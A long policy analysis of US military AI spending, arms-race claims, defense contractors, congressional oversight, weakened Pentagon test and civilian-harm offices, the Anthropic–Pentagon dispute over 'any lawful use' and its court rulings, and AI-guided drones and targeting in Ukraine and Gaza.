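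The $74.2 billion for 2027 covers an even broader range of spending. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) divides it into $53.6 billion for "drone dominance," which includes logistics and counter-drone systems, and $20.6 billion for other programs, including a drone that refuels aircraft. The separate AI figure, $58.5 billion, comes from MeriTalk, which reports that $46 billion of it would go to a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal." This spending includes a $4.2 billion line for AI infrastructure that received nothing in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*.

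Another figure, $75 billion, needs similar care. The Brennan Center says in a short explainer that the Pentagon has allocated at least that much to AI-driven programs since 2016, but in the full report Toh and Ayoub write that forecasts suggest such costs could pass $75 billion. The large programs they list add up to about that total, and several of the amounts are contract ceilings, the most the government may spend. One is a 2018 deal worth up to $22 billion for Microsoft to make augmented-reality headsets for soldiers. Microsoft never produced an effective prototype, and the Army has since moved the contract to Anduril, a weapons start-up.

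### Did the United States pass the arms-race threshold?

Scharre argued in 2021 that AI spending was far too small to meet Wallace's 10 percent threshold for an arms race. His argument was weaker by 2026. Toh and Ayoub put that year's budget at $1 trillion, a rise of more than 13 percent from the year before, or roughly 10 percent after inflation.

The Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for 2027, 44 percent more than Congress had provided for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

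AI and drones made up a large part of the increase. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $102.5 billion of the one-time money to "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy," about a tenth of the 2026 budget. If most of it was new money and everything else had stayed flat, this category alone would have brought American spending close to Wallace's threshold. The old objection that AI is too small a share of the budget to matter would not apply to a budget like this.

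But Congress may not fund the full request. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that the $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). A few days later, Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said that Congress was out of time to pass one. Coons expected a final budget closer to $1 trillion, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026). At that level, the budget would hardly grow. At $1.1 trillion, about what the Senate's appropriators proposed, it would grow by about 9 percent before inflation, which is still below the threshold.

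Wallace also measured what countries actually spend, and the Pentagon has been slow to spend its one-time money from the 2025 reconciliation law. Almost a year after Congress passed the law, the government had committed only half of the law's defense funds, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The budget's 13 percent jump in 2026 therefore overstates how fast spending rose.

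His definition also requires the rivalry to cause the growth. The largest part of the one-time request, $113 billion, was for American industry, including $49 billion for critical minerals. Some of that would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, a goal that is partly about China, but it would also please mining companies and their legislators. In their budget presentation, officials promised hundreds of thousands of jobs and listed "More Jobs" ahead of "More Capacity" and "More Strength." Rogers also mentioned a shortfall in the defense budget caused by operations in Venezuela and Iran, neither of which is a rival in AI.

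Whether there is an arms race also depends on China's spending, which is much less certain. China announced military budget increases of 7.2 percent, before adjusting for inflation, in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is below Wallace's threshold. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China spends 40 to 90 percent more than it announces. If the hidden spending grew as fast as the official budget, the overall growth rate would be the same, but nobody outside China can be sure that it does.

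The evidence is thinner for military AI. CSET estimated in 2021 that China's military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on it. That estimate is now old, and it leaves out secret projects because it relied on public purchasing records. Comparing dollars can also mislead, because China makes small drones more cheaply than the United States does. On these figures, the two countries were not in an arms race in 2026 by Wallace's test, although the United States would have met his growth condition if Congress had approved everything the president requested.

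### Firms with a reason to hurry

Huntington expected competition in quality to favor scientists and small specialist firms over mass producers. American contracts partly support his prediction. Toh and Ayoub found that between 2016 and 2025, defense revenue typically grew by 143 percent a year at Anduril and by 54 percent at Palantir, whose software runs the Maven targeting system. But each earned only about $900 million from defense in 2025, while Lockheed Martin, the largest contractor, earned $76 billion.

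Investors expect much more growth. In February 2026 the stock market valued Palantir at $324 billion, more than four of the five biggest traditional contractors. A funding round that year valued Anduril at $60 billion, about 65 times its 2025 defense revenue. Palantir also has civilian customers, but these valuations depend partly on the government buying much more. Both companies therefore have a strong interest in persuading the government to move faster.

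Palantir and Anduril still spend less on lobbying than the traditional firms. In 2025 Palantir spent $4.4 million, about double its 2020 spending, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, about triple. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million. Relative to defense revenue, though, Palantir spent about 30 times as much as Lockheed Martin. Fixed costs may explain part of the difference, since a small firm also needs an office in Washington.

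Anduril may also be learning from where the older contractors put their factories. It has opened plants in Mississippi and Georgia and plans others in Ohio and Rhode Island. Mississippi and Rhode Island are the home states of Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Anduril may have ordinary business reasons for both sites, but legislators do notice where the work goes. At a committee hearing, one senator looked forward to new drone designs from Oklahoma and California and components from New Hampshire and Florida (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

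People from the industry have also taken government posts. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army in September 2025, responsible for the Army's buying strategy. He said he would give up his remaining stock in Anduril and stay out of most matters affecting it. The Army also commissioned Palantir's chief technology officer and executives from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as reserve lieutenant colonels to advise on AI. The Army says these officers will have no part in its contracts, but Toh and Ayoub point out that the officers' advice could still lead it to use more of their companies' products.

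Emile Ayoub told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that leading AI companies had influenced policy by presenting too much regulation as a threat to national security. It is hard to know how much difference this made. Hegseth might have wanted faster purchasing anyway, and the lobbying figures are not evidence that any particular weapon skipped a test. There is still a clear conflict of interest, because people who profit from faster sales are helping to decide how the military buys and tests.

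### The case for venture-funded suppliers

Supporters of the new companies argue that these firms avoid the faults of programs like the V-22 and the F-35. The Pentagon has often developed weapons under cost-plus contracts, in which the government pays a contractor's costs and adds a fee, so taxpayers pay for most mistakes. A venture-funded firm can instead develop a product with its investors' money and sell it at a fixed price. If a drone that sells for $100,000 turns out to cost $130,000 to make, the firm loses $30,000 on each one, and if the military doesn't want the drone, the investors lose their money.

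Private money could also help testing. A firm that doesn't depend on Congress during development has no federal funding deadline to meet, so it could finish the kind of tests that the V-22's managers skipped. But investors have deadlines too, and a start-up may want a military contract to show them before it tries to raise more money. Under a fixed price, every extra test also comes out of the firm's profit, so the firm has more reason to pay for tests that prevent canceled orders than for tests that only protect bystanders.

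Newer firms are also supposed to correct faults faster. Marks told the Senate that the DAWG has operators and engineers working side by side, so that engineers hear about problems in the field and can fix them. This is an advantage for software, which a company can change in days. Microsoft's headset contract, by contrast, lasted about seven years before the Army gave it to another company.

Toh and Ayoub report that in the war in Ukraine, autonomous drones from American start-ups made errors, were difficult to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. Ukraine made only limited use of them. In one sense the market worked, because an army that fought every day found the faults and relied on other drones. In peacetime the Pentagon has no enemy jamming its drones, so it must look for such faults deliberately.

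The government may also find it hard to change suppliers. In 2025 the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Two other start-ups, Saildrone and Shield AI, rely on Palantir for important components, so Palantir also benefits when they win contracts. The risk of losing private money does much less to discipline a company once its customer cannot easily leave.

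The firms and their critics also disagree about how much the government should know about costs. A 1962 law, the Truth in Negotiations Act, made contractors certify their cost data when there was too little competition to keep prices down. The law originally applied to contracts above $100,000. By 2025, Congress had raised the threshold to $10 million, roughly a ninefold increase after inflation. Congress also exempted companies that don't usually sell to the military.

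Supporters of these changes say that the paperwork causes delays and drives away new companies, which may struggle to calculate the cost of developing software for one customer. Toh and Ayoub reply that the law mostly requires figures a company already keeps, and that the government can reimburse the cost of compliance. They cite TransDigm, a supplier of spare parts that avoided providing certified data for 95 percent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profits. The Pentagon has the same problem whenever only one company can provide what it needs, whether that is parts or AI. The Pentagon also needs performance data to judge whether a targeting program works, and Toh and Ayoub fear it may lack access to that data when the supplier owns the software.

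### How Congress slows the money down

Legislators from both parties objected to the Pentagon's plan to pay for drones through reconciliation. In June 2026, Senate appropriators called relying on reconciliation "a terrible risk" (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill*). Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House defense spending subcommittee, told Air Force officials to put their priorities in the regular budget or in a request for emergency funds.

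Part of the dispute is about who controls the money. Regular spending bills go through the appropriations committees, which attach reports that tie the money to particular budget lines. Defense money in a reconciliation bill goes through the armed services committees instead. When Congress passed about $152 billion this way in 2025, it attached no such report, so the Pentagon had more freedom to choose what to buy.

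This freedom has mixed effects on safety. The V-22's history suggests that money that stays available longer would reduce the pressure to skip tests before a deadline. But the yearly budget is Congress's best opportunity to ask what the tests found and to withhold money if it dislikes the answer. Giving a program several years of money while requiring it to report test results each year would preserve both advantages. Senate appropriators proposed new reporting requirements for 2027, but mainly to get budget details sooner.

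The appropriators did add drone money to the regular budget, but little compared with the request. The House Appropriations Committee offered the DAWG $1 billion. In *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee offered an additional $3 billion, which would probably bring the total to $4 billion. It also cut the one-time request for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield over the United States that would use AI, from about $17 billion to $9.4 billion in regular funds. Even $4 billion would be nearly 18 times what the DAWG got in 2026, so the program would still grow very fast if Congress refused more than 90 percent of the request.

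Older weapons also compete for the money. Pentagon officials said that Replicator would supplement larger weapons, not replace them, so the military must pay for both. When it tries to retire a weapon system, Congress often objects. For 2027 the Pentagon proposed to cut or end funding for Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters and for the E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft. House appropriators added money for Black Hawks, Senate appropriators added $360 million for Chinooks, and lawmakers in both chambers tried to keep the Wedgetail.

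Senate appropriators also proposed 25 extra F-35s at a cost of $4.1 billion, more than the amount they added for the DAWG. Their bill includes about $14 billion in total for the F-35, compared with $6.2 billion in its drone and counter-drone category. Huntington thought that a qualitative race need not raise spending if a military retired its old weapons, but legislators can block those retirements. Their support for older aircraft also leaves less money for new drones when the total budget is limited.

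Hearings and audits are weaker restraints. Members of Congress complained that they could not get enough information about Replicator, and Marks has said that all of the DAWG's systems are classified. Legislators can ask for secret briefings, but outside experts cannot easily check what legislators are told. The Pentagon's inspector general began looking into Replicator in July 2024, including whether its drones could cope with the distances and weather in the Pacific. The Pentagon also failed its financial audit for the ninth time in 2026, but that audit checks accounts rather than weapons, so it is much less useful for safety than the inspector general's review.

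A smaller budget doesn't necessarily produce a more careful program. In September Marks warned that the DAWG would lose momentum without new money, as Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026) reported. He seemed especially worried about his work on common standards, controls and training. Soldiers at an exercise in Alabama had told him they were using six to eight kinds of drone, each requiring different skills. If cuts fell on that work instead of purchases, the military would have fewer drones than it wanted and soldiers less prepared to use them.

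## Whether US safety rules have loosened

Since the start of 2025, the Pentagon has cut the staff who enforce several safety constraints but has left most of the underlying rules in place. The clearest policy change concerns the limits that suppliers set on how their AI is used. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use," and the AI company Anthropic lost its Pentagon work after it refused that term. Meanwhile, a Senate committee has tried to turn some of the Pentagon's own rules into law.

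### Fewer people behind the same rules

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic combat. By law, a major weapons program could not enter full production until the office's director had reported on its tests. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its use of contractors, though his order did not change that law. He said an internal review had found redundant work that no statute required and that slowed the fielding of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. For 2027 it proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

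After these cuts, the smaller central office must oversee fewer programs or oversee each one less closely, just as AI adds to its workload. The armed services have their own test agencies, but those agencies answer to the service that wants the weapon. The cuts don't prove that any particular weapon skipped a test.

The Pentagon's civilian protection offices also lost staff. In 2022 Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, approved a plan that told commanders to consider civilians throughout their planning, look into reports of harm and learn from mistakes. The Pentagon set up a center to help them, which Congress then required by law. In early 2025 officials under Hegseth moved to close both the center and the policy office for civilian harm. Because of the law, they could shrink the center but not simply abolish it. Hegseth argued more generally that the military had to become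 more lethal, and in September 2025 he told senior officers that it would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement."

The directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, has lasted better. It requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary can waive most of these requirements when the need is urgent. In July 2026, eighteen months after Hegseth took office, the Arms Control Association still described the review process as existing policy.

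The requirement for legal review is also still in place. The United States never joined the 1977 protocol that contains Article 36, but Pentagon policy has long required lawyers to check new weapons against the law of war. The autonomy directive's waiver for urgent needs doesn't cover this check. But in February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he didn't want them to be "roadblocks" to a president's orders. Lawyers who saw this may be slower to object to a weapon. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon has not increased its legal capacity to match its larger number of AI suppliers.

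### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

The Pentagon at first had no problem with Anthropic's limits on its AI model, Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare."

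Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also enforced these two limits through safeguards built into its models. But Lin found that for military work the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

In the fall of 2025, during negotiations over GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." The company went from 25 pages of restrictions to the two prohibitions, according to *US AI arms race* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times.

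Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He objected to surveillance because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still do serious harm. Better test results could remove his objection to autonomous warfare, but the one to surveillance would remain until new laws addressed it.

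Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

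Anthropic refused on February 26. In its public statement, it accepted that the government, "not private companies, makes military decisions," and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It maintained that current technology could not safely support some uses.

### The ban and the reasons for it

On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside defense. He signed a formal designation on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the justification for it, sent Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's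 products.

Michael wrote in a four-page memorandum that he feared Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also complained that the company wanted an "approval role" in military decisions. He was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. The complaint has some force, because a commander cannot plan around a call that may go unanswered. But Anthropic was offering exceptions for uses that the contract would otherwise have forbidden.

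He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. News reports in the court record identify the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael thought the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

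Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a broader case for the Pentagon that doesn't depend on sabotage. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product. Many people who dislike autonomous weapons might agree that elected officials should make the decisions about them. But Congress has passed few laws about military AI, so "lawful" covers a great deal.

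The Pentagon soon found other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the ban, and Amodei told his staff that its safeguards were "safety theater." Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon's May 1 expansion from one to eight suppliers on its most secret networks also followed the dispute. With eight suppliers, none can insist on a limit that the others don't share. In February, more than 100 Google employees had asked their company for limits like Anthropic's, but this would have meant giving up an advantage over competitors.

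Removing Claude proved harder than replacing it. In mid-July the Air Force told several of the largest contractors to clear Anthropic's products out of software for weapons and control systems by September 1, or risk losing their Pentagon business. About a month later the contractors heard that they didn't have to do so immediately, though the lawsuits could change this. The National Security Agency kept testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software weaknesses, both on American networks and as a tool for breaking into foreign ones. A former official who had left recently compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament."

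### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. Lin decided one of them on August 27. The 2010 law in her case covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it did not trust the company, citing its hostility in the press. Lin concluded that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She struck down the designation under the 2010 law and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

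The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was less sympathetic to Anthropic. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25.

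That case depended on a 2018 law with a broader definition. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the law covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely, but it shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon could not use the same version forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down during an operation. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

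Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was about deception and subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. Bot Mutiny reports her warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

Her warning matters more for safety than the fate of one model. A supplier that turned down a contract term used to risk only that contract, but Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock offering. A start-up that depends on military sales could hardly survive such losses, so it has a strong reason never to propose limits. Court records would not show the limits that companies were deterred from proposing.

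The government's lawyers also made an argument that is hard to reconcile with its policy of fielding new models quickly. At a hearing in July, Fortune (2026) reported, they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas in the majority, had called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If they are right, the problem applies equally to other suppliers' models and is a reason not to field each new one within 30 days of its release. Somewhat more reassuringly, Lin found that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version of Claude before the military may use it, and that the government never explained why such tests would miss hidden faults.

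The designation under the 2018 law was still in effect in November. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast.

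### What the 2027 defense act may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee was writing its own limits while the Pentagon was removing those set by suppliers. On June 10 the committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the yearly law that sets defense policy. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would make the autonomy directive's review process a legal requirement and add testing standards. The change would matter even where the wording stayed the same, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive and the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive it, but neither can set aside a law.

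The draft is also more specific about human control than the directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. These records could reveal mistakes by drones that are destroyed in their own attacks, if the drones transmit the records first. A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

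The draft flatly bans the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The committee largely endorses the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also assigns the shrinking operational test office to check that these systems work against a real, adapting enemy. The office could formally comply with the new law and still miss serious faults.

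The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version the week before, after charged debates on the Iran war and other subjects, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The two chambers must agree on one text. On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to put strong limits in the act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

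Some version of the Senate text has a good chance of surviving. It closely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the basic draft. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which may make Republicans more willing to write limits into law than to rely on a secretary's discretion. The provisions that cost money or create records of failure are probably the easiest to drop in negotiations.

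### Evidence against a general collapse

Even critics such as Kane and Chaudhry accept that some of the rules Hegseth removed deserved to be removed. They argue that the Pentagon's traditional practice of testing a system once and then using it indefinitely doesn't work for generative AI, which does many tasks and changes constantly. An office that replaces a single long trial with tests of each new version may end up with safer systems. So the number of canceled requirements is weak evidence of looser safety rules unless one also knows what replaced them.

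The missed July deadline for the first demonstrations of Hegseth's seven projects is also evidence against a reckless rush, though it is hard to interpret. Someone may have held the projects back because they didn't work well enough, or the offices may have lacked the people and equipment to run them. Either way, the projects missed the deadline despite six months without the old barriers, which suggests that the barriers weren't the only thing slowing the Pentagon down.

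The administration has even considered new checks. In August it talked with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies about reviewing the most powerful new models. According to *US AI arms race*, the reviews would look for risks involving biological weapons, classified systems and communications networks linked to nuclear weapons. The reviews would exempt open models, whose code users can customize, although many Chinese companies develop them and anyone could adapt one for harm.

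### Is rivalry with China the cause?

Rivalry with China is the usual explanation for haste, but three other things changed or intensified in 2025. A new administration took office with different views about war and law. It set out to shrink the federal government, and it wanted fewer regulations of every kind, including many unrelated to weapons.

The timing suggests that the cuts owe more to the change of administration than to rivalry with China. The United States was already competing with China in 2023, when the Biden administration reissued the autonomy directive and launched Replicator. At the time, it had stricter rules on civilian harm and a fully staffed test office. The cuts began within months of Trump's return to office. Most of the staff cuts came in the first half of 2025, and several affected work that has little to do with AI. This weakens the argument that the cuts came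 from a more intense rivalry as Chinese models nearly caught up by 2026.

Cost cutting is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because the $300 million that Hegseth expected to save on testing is about 0.02% of the Pentagon's 2027 budget request. A government trying to save money would be unlikely to start there while requesting a far larger budget. The saving does fit the wider effort to reduce federal staff in 2025, when the size of an office mattered more than its share of the budget. It also fits deregulation. Kane and Chaudhry trace the January strategy partly to an April 2025 executive order on streamlining defense purchases, which was not primarily about AI.

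The Anthropic dispute has several causes. The demand for "any lawful use" appears in a strategy that presents military AI as a race, so rivalry probably contributed to it. There is less evidence that rivalry motivated the punishment. In a post on February 27, Trump attacked a "radical left, woke company," and in his own post Hegseth attacked its "arrogance" and its wish for a veto. Neither man mentioned China. Lin found that they wanted to make a public example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the motive, but it pointed to a refused contract term, not a foreign rival.

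Fear of rivals also helped Anthropic. Officials kept testing Mythos because they thought they would be weaker in cyberwarfare without it, even though Anthropic was the only company that had insisted on limits. Fear of rivals can therefore protect a cautious supplier if its product is good enough and nobody else has an equivalent.

In its report on the 2027 spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee cited the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and complained about the "lagging pace" at which the military buys new technology. Facing the same four countries, senators on the Armed Services Committee wrote stricter rules for AI weapons. Reed and Coons, who sponsored the rules, also help oversee defense policy and spending. Evidently people can take the rivalry seriously and still want more testing, although senators don't have to meet the deadlines that their rules might push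 back.

Comparing military safety offices with civilian ones that have no foreign competitor would provide better evidence. In a hypothetical case where staff fell by 50 percent in the offices that check weapons and by 40 percent in offices that check food or aircraft, rivalry could plausibly account for only the extra ten percentage points. If the civilian offices had lost no staff, the case that rivalry caused the cuts would be much stronger. Comparing the US with Japan and Australia would also help, since both worry about China but are not governed by the Trump administration.

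The Barrier Removal Board's decisions would be even better evidence of whether the race is loosening the rules. If the board mostly waives tests for drones and other systems that a war with China would require, and its members cite Chinese progress when they do so, the race is probably a real cause. If it waives requirements just as readily for payroll software, the race is more likely an excuse. A later administration will provide more evidence, because it will inherit the rivalry and can choose whether to rebuild the test office. Rivalry may matter most then, since a president who restores the old staff will be accused of slowing the country down.

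## What recent wars show about human control and checks on targets

Wars show how people check targets when they are in a hurry, not just how a military's rules and staffing prepare them to do it. The evidence here comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, Israel's war in Gaza and the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. The war in Ukraine is the only one of the three in which two armies have been improving AI-enabled weapons against each other. Hamas had nothing like Israel's targeting software, and Iran was not competing with the United States to build a better Maven, so keeping up with a rival's AI can't be the main reason for any loosening of checks in Gaza or Iran.

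### Ukraine: how jamming led to self-guiding drones

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small aircraft with an explosive charge and a camera. Its pilot watches the video through goggles and steers by radio. The enemy can stop the drone by jamming the radio signal with noise. The link tends to fail at the end of the flight, when the pilot needs it most, because the drone drops low, where hills and buildings block the signal, and the target may carry its own jammer.

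Jamming works very well against drones. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), Watling and Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Two years later, in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, they wrote that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets.

Both armies first changed their drones' radio frequencies, and both responded with jammers that covered more frequencies. In 2024 Russia began using drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, and Ukraine followed. Nobody can jam a cable, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag.

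Last-mile guidance lets a drone keep steering toward its target despite jamming, without a cable. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers to keep it centered. The software needs no outside signal, so a jammer near the target can't interrupt the guidance.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) reported that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An army uses almost seven drones for each hit at a 15 percent hit rate, but only one or two at 75 percent. If a drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $100 (round figures for illustration), the cost of a hit falls from about $3,300 to $800. At those costs, an army would want the software even if its enemy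 had no AI.

Self-guiding drones were still rare in 2024, when about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought had AI. In 2025 the American company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. The totals have probably grown a lot since, but reliable later counts are hard to find.

Defenses against self-guided drones have been mostly physical. Soldiers hang nets over roads, hide vehicles better, and shoot drones down with shotguns or other drones. Camouflage is especially effective against software that must find targets on its own. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, interviewed Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer at Aero Center, who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in an American strike on an Iranian school. Matviyuk said that automatic targeting finds "less than half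 of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged, according to Air Force Times.

His figure is compatible with Bondar's because hers is for drones that a person has already pointed at a target, while his is for software that has to find the target itself. The gap between the two figures is a good practical reason to keep the pilot, whatever the law requires.

Russia has gone further anyway. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said the Russian V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself, and the Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia did much the same a year later. The human role has shrunk in steps. At first a pilot steered the drone until impact and could turn it away at the last second if a child ran into view. With last-mile guidance, the pilot still chooses the target but may be unable to call off the attack once the link fails. With the V2U, a person may choose only the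 area it searches.

The drone war between Russia and Ukraine is the closest thing to an observed race in AI weapons. It moved fast, but unusually for an arms race, each side was mainly trying to beat the other's jammers rather than its AI. Even if a treaty had kept AI out of Russian drones, Ukraine would have had almost as much reason to put AI in its own.

Human control did not guarantee restraint, either. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity in Kherson province by hunting civilians with short-range drones. The pilots could see on live video whom they were about to kill. Requiring a person to approve each target protects civilians only from being attacked by mistake, and only if that person wants to avoid such mistakes.

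### Gaza: twenty seconds for each name

Israel used AI mainly to choose targets, while crewed aircraft did much of the bombing. One system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war its new system produced 100 in a day.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender, which recommended people as targets, comes from Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024) in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender used mass surveillance of Gaza's residents to rate each person from 1 to 100 on how likely he was to be a militant. At its peak, its list of suspected militants had about 37,000 names. Someone had to choose the cutoff rating for targets, and the officers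 said that it changed. Commanders could lower it to get more targets.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then allowed officers to act on the list without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when listed men had entered their homes, where the army often bombed them.

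If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list would have included 3,700 people who were not militants. The figure is rough because the error rate came from one early sample, and the army did not attack everyone on the list. A 20-second check that a target is male would catch few of these errors, since most of the people wrongly listed would also be men.

Misidentification was probably not the largest source of civilian deaths. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. A limit of 15 would have permitted 15,000 civilian deaths in strikes on 1,000 junior militants, even if every militant had been correctly identified.

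The Israeli military rejected much of this. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and Israeli rules. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

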